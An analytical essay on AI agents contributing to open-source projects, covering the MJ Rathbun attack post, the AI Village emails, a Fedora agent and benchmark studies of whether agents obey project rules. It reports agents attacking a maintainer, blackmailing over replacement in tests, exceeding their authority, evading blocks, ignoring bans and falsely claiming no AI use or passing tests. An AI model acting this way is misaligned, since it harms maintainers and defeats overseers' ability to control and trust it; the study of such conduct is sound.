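An account's posting times can look automatic even when a person ordered one of the posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate scheduled posts on Moltbook from ones that a person prompted, using the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. Perfectly regular posting scores 0, and the study treats scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous scheduling. Suppose an agent posts every 30 minutes for 59 hours, which makes 118 equal gaps, and its operator orders one extra post ten minutes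 after a scheduled one. One 30-minute gap becomes gaps of 10 and 20 minutes, and the score rises from 0 to about 0.07, still well below 0.5.

An operator could send the agent a private message without disturbing its schedule, and the agent could act on it at its next scheduled run. The Moltbook study also leaves out comments because they are reactions to what others do, and much of Rathbun's GitHub activity was also reactive. Shambaugh plotted that activity by time of day and thought the result mostly reflected when people in the United States were online.

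Shambaugh also argues that the agent researched and wrote its posts, each about 1,000 words, too quickly for a person to have done it by hand. The speed makes a human author unlikely, but a person could still have typed one sentence asking for the post.

### Experiments on obstructed agents

Before the matplotlib case, the best-known evidence on how agents respond to obstruction came from Anthropic's tests in 2025. Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to reveal the affair. The tests showed that models could behave this way in a scenario built to tempt them, but did not measure how often an ordinary refusal would lead an agent to respond similarly.

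No experiment in 2026 appears to have replayed a rejected pull request with different models or personality files. A useful experiment would send an agent the same closing comment many times, remove one line of SOUL.md at a time, repeat this with each model, and count the attacks. Without that, nobody can say whether Rathbun's setup would produce an attack post half the time or one time in a thousand.

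The closest substitute is *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which varied the same components in agents on Moltbook. The study ran 13 OpenClaw agents for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One had the default set-up, and each of the other 12 differed from it in SOUL.md, the model or the operating rules in AGENTS.md. The study measured how argumentative the agents were by counting phrases such as "I disagree" and "However" and dividing by the number of sentences.

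The default agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 10.8%. An agent with the same model and a SOUL.md that called for debate scored 32.7%. Changing only the model moved the score less, from 13.6% for Qwen 3.6 Plus to 20.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents averaged roughly 6% whether their rewritten operating rules told them to check each action for accuracy and safety first or let them post freely.

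These results make it plausible that a combative file produces a combative agent, and that the model matters too. But they are limited evidence about the matplotlib case, because each setting had only one agent, the count includes every "But", and disagreeing on a forum is very different from researching and attacking a named person.

Wilson and colleagues also blocked their agents from editing SOUL.md, to prevent the personality drift they describe as "documented" in Shambaugh's case. Shambaugh treats the drift only as a possibility.

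*Agents of Chaos* (2026) suggests that ordering an attack takes little effort. In one case study, a researcher impersonated an agent's owner, made up an emergency involving defamatory claims about someone, and told the agent to spread the story. The agent emailed its full mailing list and people outside it, and tried to post on Moltbook.

### Three explanations

The operator may have ordered the attack, or seen it coming and approved it. They are anonymous, their account of events and the SOUL.md could be invented, and they could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours. A sceptic on Hacker News noted that a human evidently had access to the blog throughout, since the operator published their account there. Évelyne, a commenter on Shambaugh's post, thought the attack too different in tone from the agent's other writing, and suggested that the operator had been role-playing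 through the agent and took the rejection personally.

The main difficulty with this explanation is motive. An operator would have had little reason to expect the post to go viral, and Shambaugh thinks the apology and the absence of further attacks don't fit a troll. But these facts would fit an operator who lost their temper once and regretted it.

The operator's instructions may also have made an attack likely without anyone asking for one. This explanation needs the fewest assumptions beyond what the operator admits. They gave the agent a blog, told it to write about its dealings on GitHub, and told it to answer comments without asking them first. If they also wrote the combative lines in SOUL.md, as the spelling mistakes suggest, they had given the agent nearly everything it needed to write the post.

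The agent may instead have written those lines itself. The default template invites such edits, the operator says they barely supervised it, and much of the file reads like AI-written text. But the prompt in OpenClaw's guide could explain most of that text without gradual edits by the agent.

Shambaugh's 75% estimate that the agent operated autonomously covers both the case where the operator wrote the file and the case where the agent edited it itself. He thinks the operator probably wrote several lines and the agent added or changed others. The estimate is his judgement, and he was the target of the attack, but this combination fits the file's two writing styles better than either explanation alone.

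Others think even this goes too far. In a comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), a security writer's short post about the case, Daniel Feenberg objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. He also wrote that there was no evidence of it acting without supervision, which overlooks the 59 hours. He has a point about the attack itself, because any message that would settle the question would be in a private log.

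*Acting with AI* (2026), a legal paper that works through a similar case, lists the records an investigator would want, including operator prompts, blog drafts, scheduled tasks and logs showing which model was running when. For Rathbun, the most useful records would be the operator's messages between the closure and the post, and dated versions of SOUL.md. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history before the operator came forward. The operator supplied one version and said they couldn't date the changes.

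Shambaugh argues that whether a person ordered the attack matters less than people think. If someone did, he reasons, anyone can now run a harassment campaign with few resources and be hard to trace. If no one did, software attacked a person who was blocking its task. A Hacker News comment, evidently his, calls the unprompted case worse because it would mean that random drift is enough to produce an attack.

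The distinction probably matters little to the person under attack, but it matters more to anyone trying to prevent the next case. Locking SOUL.md would stop an agent from rewriting its own character, but it wouldn't stop an operator from writing the combative lines or asking for the attack.

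## Other episodes, and how common they are

During the matplotlib dispute, MJ Rathbun had pull requests open at several other projects. Other people's agents also contacted developers in the months around the dispute. None of the best-documented of these cases ended in an attack on a named person.

### The same agent at SymPy

One of Rathbun's pull requests was number 29145 at SymPy, the symbolic mathematics library. Manita and Amari date it to 11 February 2026 in one passage and 12 February in another. According to Rathbun's log, SymPy's automated checks require a block of release notes in the description, so the agent added one that read "NO ENTRY". The agent also asked its operator which name and email address to give for SymPy's list of contributors.

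A day after matplotlib closed the account's pull request, people at SymPy recognised the account and reported it on their project's mailing list. SymPy had adopted an AI policy weeks earlier, after a long discussion on the same list about poor AI-generated pull requests. A list member now pointed out that the policy assumed "that a human is operating and is responsible for the contribution", whereas with an agent "no human will be held accountable".

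That is a little too strong, because Rathbun did have an operator, and SymPy could have held that person to the policy if anyone had known who they were. Manita proposed an amendment on autonomous agents the next day, but SymPy closed it unmerged on 9 March. Manita and Amari call the gap unresolved, though Manita wrote the proposal and, by their own account, SymPy rejected the agent's request anyway. SciPy's *AI Policy*, largely based on SymPy's, does forbid an agent to write code and submit it autonomously.

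A maintainer of AiiDA closed one pull request as a duplicate and offered a co-author credit on the earlier one. At PySCF, a maintainer commented that the account belonged to an OpenClaw model and suggested blocking it. The agent's log then listed, as a decision for the operator, whether to close the PySCF request and reopen it "from a different account". If the operator had agreed, the maintainer's warning about the original account would have been mostly useless.

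The agent did not respond to these setbacks with a second attack post, although its set-up was much the same. But these were milder than the setback at matplotlib, and the agent had already published its apology.

### The AI Village emails

An earlier episode had a known operator from the start. In AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, several language models share a group chat, have their own computers and pursue a goal for hours a day. On 22 December 2025, Sage told its ten agents to perform as many "random acts of kindness" as they could that week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

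AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own page on that week, summarizes what followed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary, which may contain errors. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to thank open-source maintainers by email, starting with the maintainer of core-js, a widely used JavaScript library. Some developers hide their email addresses on their GitHub profiles, but the agent found that adding ".patch" to the URL of a commit (a saved code change) displays its author's email address.

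By Christmas Day the count had reached 157 acts, but the summary includes only one confirmed warm reply, from someone with a chair-caning business. The agents had been carefully checking that each message appeared in the sent folder, which didn't show whether the recipient was glad to get it.

Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, received one of these emails on Christmas Day and responded furiously in public. Willison traced the email to AI Village, whose website lets visitors replay what the agents did. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied "Stop," and Dan Abramov, a well-known JavaScript developer, wrote to the agents that spamming people was not a kindness.

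On 26 December, Sage barred the agents from emailing anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents then began preparing open-source contributions, and within the hour Sage banned GitHub pull requests and comments too. The agents complied with both bans. Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, accepted that Pike had had "a strong negative experience", as Gizmodo reported, but defended the project as a way to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

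The email episode shows how much difference a reachable operator makes. Sage changed the instructions within about a day of the complaints, while Rathbun's operator left that agent running for six days after the attack. The email episode has little bearing on how agents respond to rejection, because the recipients hadn't refused anything before the emails arrived.

### An agent looking for work

In February 2026, Nolan Lawson, who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB, received an email from "Kai Gritun". According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), the sender claimed to be "an autonomous AI agent" with "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw" and offered to contribute to important projects. A person could have written that introduction, so it is weak evidence that an AI agent was acting on its own.

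Lawson works for Socket, a developer security company that called the behaviour "reputation farming". An agent can collect accepted contributions across many projects much faster than a person can. Maintainers may then trust the account because of its record, and whoever controls it could use that trust to slip harmful code into software that other programs depend on. Socket was warning about a future attack, and it sells protection against such attacks. But the concern applies even if the agent has no bad intentions, since its operator could change its instructions or sell the account.

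### The Fedora account

In May 2026, an apparent agent got code into a release of Anaconda, the installer that Fedora and some other Linux distributions use. Adam Williamson, who works on Fedora's quality assurance, wrote publicly on 27 May to a contributor whose account seemed to be running an unsupervised AI system. According to *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), the account had assigned itself dozens of bug reports for software it had no authority over, and had closed others with comments that repeated the original complaint or gave a plausible but doubtful explanation.

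The agent also sent Anaconda a pull request that it described as a fix for an installation failure. The patch instead preserved a kernel option that seemed unrelated to the failure. When a maintainer objected, the agent kept posting generated justifications until the maintainer gave in and merged it. The Anaconda team later reversed the change, but It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* reports that two related pull requests had already gone out in version 45.5.

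This agent got further with polite persistence than Rathbun did with an attack. Martin Kolman of the Anaconda team wrote that he spent a lot of time on requests from what looked like an eager newcomer, whose replies were slightly odd but always plausible.

Williamson inferred from the style of the comments and the pattern of activity that an agent was at work. The contributor then told him that someone had stolen their login details and that they had not been running the agent. Williamson was not convinced, because the GitHub account the contributor now called genuine was an hour old and the recent emails did not read like the person's earlier ones. He thought the story might be true, the contributor might have been running the agent all along, or an attacker might still control the email account. It's FOSS reports the theft as fact, but the evidence does not establish it.

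Fedora removed the account's privileges, and Williamson warned the other projects that had received requests. He found nothing outright malicious. The suspicious activity in the bug tracker had begun on 7 April, seven weeks before he raised it. Kolman compared the episode to the preparation for the XZ attack of 2024, in which a contributor to a compression tool built up trust before planting a backdoor. He said another such attempt might look very similar, but did not claim that this was one.

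These episodes are a poor sample because they became known through a famous recipient, a security company or an alert maintainer. An agent that made small, correct fixes without attracting attention would not be among them. Manita and Amari, whose evidence runs to early May, also caution that most of the direct record of autonomous contributions comes from one account, crabby-rathbun.

### Counting unwanted requests

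*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) comes closest to a measurement at the level of individual projects. "AI slop" is maintainers' term for AI-generated contributions that take more effort to review than they are worth. Some maintainers add "slop" to a pull request's title or label when they reject it. The researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for "slop" and similar phrases, and one of them checked all 1,959 matches by hand. Removing 173 false matches left 1,786 pull requests, opened between July 2024 and July 2026.

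The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to a peak of 342 in May, then stayed almost level at 327 in June and 335 in July. The researchers acknowledge that some of the increase may only reflect the spread of the word "slop".

The flagged requests went to 76 of the 10,000 repositories. Two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers library and a Python tool called Click, received 42% of them, while half of the affected projects received fewer than five. *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (Axios, March 2026) had reported that AI slop was hitting the most popular projects, which have more people to deal with it, and that maintainers of smaller projects feared being next.

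The requests came from 1,074 accounts. Most opened only one flagged request, and the busiest opened 52. The requests therefore don't appear to come from a few very active agents, although one operator can run several accounts.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Merged | 11 requests (0.6%) |
| Closed without merging | 1,748 requests (97.9%) |
| Time to closure, unmerged requests | Median 0.27 days (about six and a half hours), mean 3.25 days |
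| Disclosed AI use at the start | 13.9% |
| Disclosed AI use after a maintainer asked | 1.6% |
| Author protested the flag or closure | 4.1% |

The low merge rate is weak evidence of how AI-written code fares in general. Maintainers mostly use the slop label on requests they are turning down and would rarely give it to a good AI-written request, so a sample of labeled requests is almost bound to have a very low merge rate. This also limits Raskin and colleagues' comparison with the rate of about 85% found in a study of pull requests from before AI coding tools.

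Maintainers who want to know whether a contributor used AI usually have to work it out themselves, and contributors rarely admitted it when asked. Some may have had nothing to disclose, since the researchers relied on maintainers' judgement and a beginner's clumsy code can look generated.

The share of authors who protested is the figure most relevant to the matplotlib case. About 73 authors objected in any way, whether by questioning the decision, asking for the request to be reopened or lashing out at the maintainers. Even a mild complaint was therefore unusual. But the researchers examined only the pull requests, so they would have missed an angry blog post unless someone had linked to it.

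The figure of 76 projects is a minimum, because many maintainers close bad requests without labelling them, and a request like Rathbun's would count only if someone had used one of the search terms in its title or labels. Maintainers also often give no explanation. The paper's summary says they gave none for most of the requests, but its table lists 439 with no stated reason, about a quarter.

In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied more than two million pull requests and issues from 294 widely used projects, without needing labels to identify AI-assisted contributions. They treated 2025 as the year when AI-assisted contribution became routine, and compared each measure with a statistical projection of its earlier trend. The volume of pull requests rose and merge rates fell. For people who contributed only once, the merge rate was 18.18% below the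 projected level.

This method includes the unlabelled requests that Raskin and colleagues missed, but it also attributes to AI the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. Record numbers of beginners joined GitHub around that time, and beginners' requests would probably have had a lower merge rate even without AI.

### Telling unattended agents from people using AI

Both studies mix unattended agents with people who used AI to write a change and then submitted it themselves. Maintainers often can't tell the two apart either. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes an account, almost inactive since 2018, that opened three pull requests to correct spelling and grammar in code comments. Claude had made the fixes and listed itself as co-author. "Maybe it even opened the PRs itself, who knows," Neil wrote. The corrections were accurate,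 but Neil closed all three requests without comment, suspecting they were meant to improve somebody's profile.

Researchers trying to distinguish agents from people generally rely on traces the tools leave, such as a bot's account name or a line in the description. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) sorts pull requests this way, but cautions that its "human" group is only the group with no detected traces. Requests made with the widely used coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex appear under the developer's own account. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of more than 180 million repositories, found configuration files for GitHub Copilot in 92,276 projects but traces of it in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

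Even a clear trace shows only that a tool was involved. In *PR descriptions being deleted*, a discussion on SymPy's mailing list in February, one participant guessed that pull requests without the project's template mostly came from AI agents, because people had opened them without using the website. The participant added that this didn't mean the agents were autonomous, since a person might have told the tool to open the request.

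The traces suggest rapid growth. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) reports that, in projects that had adopted coding agents, the agents' share of all commits except those by conventional bots rose from 1.6% to 6.7% in one quarter. Much of that could be developers using agents on their own projects, which creates no work for strangers.

Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, distinguishes between who starts a pull request and who authorises the merge. For some tools, a person reviews nearly every agent-written request, while for others most are merged with no recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) notes that a maintainer may read a request without commenting, so the lack of a recorded review doesn't prove that nobody read it. In its sample, 58% of the reviewed agent-written requests had only AI reviewers.

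These figures describe how maintainers reviewed requests after they arrived, which does not show whether a person checked them before submission. None of these studies gives the share of requests that came from unattended agents. To measure it, researchers would need operators' records of whether a person approved each submission.

### The cost of submitting and the cost of reviewing

For a maintainer with a long queue, the time each request takes matters more than who or what sent it. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes the queue at Apache DataFusion, an open-source database query engine, which had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled between June and October.

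One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Other accounts submitted to more than 20 projects within 30 days, and some opened over 500 requests in total. Lamb infers that most of the new requests came from short prompts with little or no human checking. The speed makes this likely, but he could not see how the submitters produced them. The number of open requests can also rise when reviewers slow down, though the jump in first-time contributors suggests that submissions did increase.

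If a maintainer spent 30 minutes on each of those 12 requests (an illustrative figure, not one from DataFusion), reviewing the batch would take six hours, at least twice as long as the account took to submit it. To keep pace, the maintainer would have to finish each review in less than 15 minutes, without breaks or other work. At 30 minutes each, a queue of 500 requests would take 250 hours, or more than six full-time weeks.

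The comparison still understates the imbalance, because the three hours are elapsed time, not time a person spent working. If an unattended agent opened the 12 requests, its operator may have spent only a minute on them, writing the instruction.

A maintainer can dismiss some pull requests at a glance, but others take far more than half an hour. Lamb describes one that began with more than 1,200 changed lines and had 191 when DataFusion merged it after several rounds of revision.

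AI-generated code may also take slightly longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If review time grew in proportion, the six hours in the example would become about 6.7. That increase is small compared with the drop in the effort needed to produce a request, so the burden comes mainly from the number of requests.

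Lamb thinks most of the people responsible mean well. He gives "find and fix bugs in open source projects" as an example of a prompt that sounds harmless but has bad effects, and Rathbun's operator gave that agent almost the same instruction. Lamb argues that when a patch took real effort to write, the effort was evidence that the author cared about the project, so a careful review was a fair response. Now that someone can get a patch from a one-sentence prompt, submitting one doesn't provide that evidence.

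The requests also used up shared computing capacity. On some days in the autumn, DataFusion's automated tests took more than seven hours to start. The project has since limited how many requests an outsider can have open at once, but the total was still rising in early December.

AI submissions also harm other contributors. In *AI-assisted SymPy audit*, a mailing-list thread from June 2026, a SymPy reviewer wrote that people were opening more AI pull requests than the project could handle, and that most pull requests from newcomers "pretty much just get ignored right now". In messages collected by Afroz and colleagues, one mentor said they had enjoyed helping beginners through their mistakes, but now felt they were doing "free work for robots to validate their code".

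Some maintainers welcome AI-assisted contributions. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, involve AI in some way. Early ones were often plainly wrong, but over the past year most have been close to a correct fix, and he is grateful for them. He runs AI review tools, which he pays for himself, on each request before reading it closely.

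His main reason for welcoming the requests is that each one represents a problem a real user ran into. That is true when someone hits a bug and asks an AI to fix it, but not when an agent has been told to keep looking for bugs in software its operator may never have used. De Icaza once found a copy of SwiftTerm in which somebody had apparently set an autonomous agent to fix every open issue in quick succession. The copy's owner never submitted the changes, and de Icaza judged that none of them was worth merging.

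## Whether agents find and obey a project's written rules

Many projects have responded to the rise in AI submissions with written rules on what they will accept. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) tracked 92 policy files devoted to AI. Projects had created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised about half of the 92. When an agent works unattended, no person reads the policy before the pull request goes out, so the rules have an effect only if the agent finds and follows them.

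### What projects tell unattended agents

Hora and colleagues classified 281 AI policies by hand. They found 245 in the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and took the other 36 from well-known projects and organisations such as the Linux kernel. Their search found no AI policy in about seven in eight of the popular repositories.

Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Most policies (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing and understanding the code, and 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use.

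Most of the permissive policies require human review, so they exclude unattended agents in practice, though few do so by name. Hora and colleagues counted 26 bans on autonomous agents, which make up 13.8% of the measures against AI slop they recorded but come from at most 9.3% of the policies. Their conclusion that autonomous agents "remain largely forbidden" holds only if requirements for human involvement also count as bans.

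Some policies (27.8%) forbid AI in comments, discussions or reviews, often while allowing it in code. A person who used AI to write a patch can comply by answering the reviewer in their own words, but an unattended agent breaks the rule with its first reply.

Manita and Amari found a similar gap when they compared six organisations. Only LLVM and matplotlib explicitly addressed autonomous agents. The other four (SymPy, OpenInfra, the Apache Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation) assigned responsibility to "the contributor" and did not cover contributions made without human approval.

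A few projects address agents directly. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, tells a fully autonomous agent not to contribute and to update its memory or configuration to exclude llama.cpp from its list of targets. The second instruction suits OpenClaw, because an agent that declined without recording the decision could come back in its next session. DSPy, a framework for building programs around language models, tells agents not to open pull requests and adds, "Instruct your user to submit the contribution themselves."

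Both instructions require the agent to follow a stranger's file over its operator's orders. An operator who has told the agent to find bugs and open pull requests may not welcome a message saying it has stopped.

A model policy from Scientific Python, a community of scientific-computing projects, requires contributors to name the AI tool they used, which an agent can easily do. The policy also excludes pull requests "opened by a fully autonomous agent", a rule that an unattended agent can obey only by not submitting. This is a restraint rule, meaning one that tells an agent not to contribute or to leave a step to a human.

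*You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) examined why projects write such rules, using policies from 209 projects, some of which are also in the larger survey. The projects wanted to protect maintainers' attention, keep someone accountable, keep review exchanges worthwhile, address legal and quality concerns, and leave room for newcomers to learn. Most of these reasons still apply when a patch is correct, so an agent can't infer from passing tests that its contribution is welcome.

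### Where an agent would have to look

Projects may also split their rules across several files. An early 2026 version of llama.cpp's *AGENTS.md* instructed agents to tell their users that the project did not accept AI-generated pull requests. The requirements to disclose AI use and review the code by hand were in *CONTRIBUTING.md*. Many coding agents load *AGENTS.md* automatically, so an agent could start work having read the ban but not the disclosure requirement.

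Most projects have no file for agents. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active repositories in October. Only 26.3% had AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, the equivalent file for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, though the share was 59.6% among the 89 repositories with the most stars. Of the 6,006 repositories with either file, 2,566 had only AGENTS.md, which Claude Code did not read automatically until 18 September 2026. Before then, it read the file only if a CLAUDE.md file pointed to it or the agent opened it on its own.

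An agent can't safely apply one project's rules to another. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, requires an "Assisted-by" line that names the AI tool and model. Requests, a popular Python library for fetching web pages, requires contributors to remove any AI co-author tags, which some coding tools add by default. Zarzycki found that 7.4% of files with rules on commit messages prohibit AI attribution and 3.5% require it. For pull-request descriptions, more files require disclosure (5.7%) than prohibit it (1.9%). These percentages are approximate because a language model classified the rules and a person checked only a small sample.

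### How RepoComplianceBench tests agents

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, built a benchmark called RepoComplianceBench to measure whether agents find such rules and follow them. They collected 455 rules from 102 communities, then searched about 16,200 closed issues for simple bugs in projects that already had the relevant rule when the bug was still open. The final set has 106 issues from 49 repositories, each paired with one of four types of rule:

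- Refuse: the project bans AI contributions, so the agent should decline.
- Disclose: the agent must state that AI produced or assisted with the work.
- Verify: the agent must run certain checks before submitting.
- Hand off: the agent must leave a step to a human, such as writing the fix or opening the pull request.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Each agent received an issue to fix and a copy of the repository from just before the real fix, with all later history removed so it couldn't look up the answer. It had to produce commits and a pull-request description, none of which went to the actual project.

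In the unaided condition, the agent worked in the repository as it was. In the reminder condition, the researchers added one sentence to AGENTS.md requiring AI-assisted contributions to comply with the repository's AI policy. In the quotation condition, they quoted the exact rule there instead. The feedback condition began after an unaided run that had broken the rule. In the same session, the researchers sent the agent a single message naming the clause and asking it to correct its submission.

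A program checked facts it could read directly from the record, such as whether a test had run. A language model judged the rest by answering fixed questions, citing evidence from the agent's log for each answer. Uncertain answers and partial compliance counted as failures. Two of the researchers independently labelled a sample of runs to calibrate this judge, and a later human audit of randomly chosen decisions found no errors.

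To count as refusing, an agent had to state that it was declining because the project didn't accept AI contributions. GPT-5.3-Codex ended 19 runs on banned work without a contribution, but none counted as refusals because it had failed or abandoned the task without mentioning the policy. Verification was much easier to pass, since an agent only had to run one of the required checks, even if the check failed. For disclosure, the agent had to name the company whose model it was running on, and it got no credit for text already in the project's template.

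### What the agents did

The agents hardly ever looked for the rules. In unaided runs where the software didn't load the relevant file automatically, they opened it in 12 of 347 cases (3.5%). Of the 248 violations in unaided runs, the agent had not opened the policy in 242.

Agents may read contribution guides more often when the task gives them a reason to. Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026) reports that the maintainer of awesome-mcp-servers, a popular list of tools that AI models can connect to, added a note to CONTRIBUTING.md offering automated agents faster merging if they put three robot emoji in the title. In the next 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the emoji. An agent adding an entry to a list probably needs the guide for the format, whereas one fixing a bug can finish without it. The note also offered a reward for a small extra step, so the result is weak evidence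 of how the same agents would respond to a ban. Some of the 21 may also have come from people who wanted faster merging.

The table gives compliance rates in the benchmark. The rates after feedback include both runs that complied from the start and runs that the agent corrected.

| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
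| Refuse | Rule quoted | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Refuse | After feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Disclose | Unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| Disclose | Rule quoted | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| Disclose | After feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Verify | Unaided | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| Verify | Rule quoted | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| Verify | After feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Hand off | Unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
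| Hand off | After feedback | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents had rarely seen the rule on verification, so their unaided rates mostly reflect habit. GPT-5.5 usually runs tests whether or not a project requires them, and GPT-5.3-Codex usually doesn't. Quoting the rule barely changed either model's behavior. But GPT-5.3-Codex was able to run the checks it had skipped, and did so in all 27 cases when a message named the missing check.

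Disclosure was easier to improve in advance. The general reminder raised GPT-5.5's disclosure rate from 40% to 60%, but not Sonnet's. Quoting the rule raised both rates above 75%. Neither method worked on DeepSeek, but it usually added a disclosure after direct feedback.

The ban on AI contributions had almost no effect. GPT-5.5 declined in one of 30 runs after the reminder and in three of 30 with the ban quoted, while the other agents never declined. After feedback that they had broken a ban, Sonnet withdrew its contribution in 7 of 30 cases, DeepSeek in 4 of 27, GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30, and GPT-5.5 in none of 30. The paper's abstract states that agents never refused under any condition, which is slightly too strong.

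Only DeepSeek ever handed off a step to a human, in three of nine cases after feedback. The researchers couldn't estimate how a reminder or quotation affected compliance with the hand-off rules, probably because most of these rules were already in files that the agents load automatically, and the researchers ran such cases only unaided. If so, the zero rates for hand-offs are more worrying than those for refusal, because the agents had the rule from the start and still did the human's part themselves.

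Handing off to a human would be even harder for some unattended agents. The operator of one agent, MJ Rathbun, had told it to respond to comments without asking, so pausing for a human would have gone against its instructions.

### False disclosures

Some agents made false disclosures. When Yang and colleagues told them to disclose AI use, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed the work as "Claude" or "Claude Code", which are another company's products. This is largely why GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55% on disclosure after feedback. In other runs, agents ticked a box in the project's template stating that no AI had been involved.

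The wrong company name may be an error rather than an attempt to deceive. A model can't reliably identify which product it is unless its prompt includes that information, and it may reproduce the disclosure it has been exposed to most often. Zarzycki found Claude markers in 88% of the repositories that had agent instruction files and at least one recent commit marked as AI-assisted. A model asked to credit an AI might therefore name Claude by default. Yang and colleagues suggest having the software that runs the model insert the correct name.

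An agent does more damage by ticking the "no AI" box than by naming the wrong company, which at least lets the maintainer know that AI wrote the code. A maintainer who believes the ticked box may spend an evening coaching what they think is a beginner.

Some agents in the benchmark also falsely claimed that all tests had passed, though their logs showed no such test. Glama reports that in real submissions, some bots claimed that required checks were passing when they weren't. A maintainer who relies on a written assurance could therefore be worse off than one who didn't ask for any.

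### Why restraint rules fail

Yang and colleagues argue that agents follow instructions that extend their work, such as running another test or adding a line about AI, but resist instructions that undo it, such as withdrawing a patch. They suspect training is responsible, because developers reward coding models for finishing tasks and seldom for deciding not to start. They conclude that a project serious about a ban must enforce it outside the agent.

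Reluctance to discard finished work could explain why feedback persuaded few agents to withdraw, even though the same kind of message brought verification to 90% or more. The quotation results fit this explanation less well. In that condition, agents could read the ban before writing any code, so if this reluctance were the main cause, they should have declined more often at that point than they withdrew after finishing. Only GPT-5.5 did so. Sonnet declined in none of 30 runs beforehand and withdrew in 7 of 30 afterwards, and DeepSeek and GPT-5.3-Codex also withdrew more often than they declined.

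The comparison is imperfect because the quoted rule was in a file, while the feedback addressed the agent directly. Still, it suggests that the problem starts when the agent accepts the task, before it has written a patch to defend.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, found the same tendency with no project rule involved. They gave agents 200 reports of bugs that someone had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. The agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model.

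The wording of the prompt made a large difference. With only the bug report, GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone 60.5% of the time. This fell to 36.5% when the prompt explicitly instructed it to edit the code, and to 47.5% when it was instructed to reproduce the bug first. Telling the model that it could abstain if there was nothing to fix raised the rate to 88.5%. Giving it more time to reason had no significant effect. However, the option to abstain also made the model less likely to edit code when someone had fixed a bug badly or only in part. It did so in 6.4% of these cases, down from roughly 23%.

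Gloaguen and colleagues also point to training as a cause, because its tasks nearly always require a change. This is plausible, but neither team tested it by training a model differently. Rewording the bans would be an easier experiment. Yang and colleagues quoted each rule as the project wrote it and did not test a version saying that declining counts as completing the task. DSPy's instruction to hand the work to the user is close to such a version, since it gives the agent something else to do.

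Agents aren't generally averse to removing code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Codex rewrote working code to match an outdated AGENTS.md in 20 of 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Codex hadn't written that code, so the result doesn't show that it would discard its own patch. But it does show that an agent may too readily follow instructions in AGENTS.md on how to do a task, even though it ignores an instruction there not to do the task.

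The agents may have resisted the ban partly because they were following the user's instruction to fix an issue, while the ban came from a third party. Developers also try to make models less likely to follow instructions in files, because attackers can plant instructions there to sabotage a task. These efforts could help explain why quoting the ban in a file had so little effect, but not why agents kept their patches after direct feedback.

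Yang and colleagues also argue that stronger models are less likely to withdraw, but their evidence is thin. GPT-5.5 withdrew in none of 30 cases and the weaker GPT-5.3-Codex in two, and the researchers acknowledge that a difference of one or two runs is within the noise. GPT-5.5 was also the only agent that declined after reading the ban in advance.

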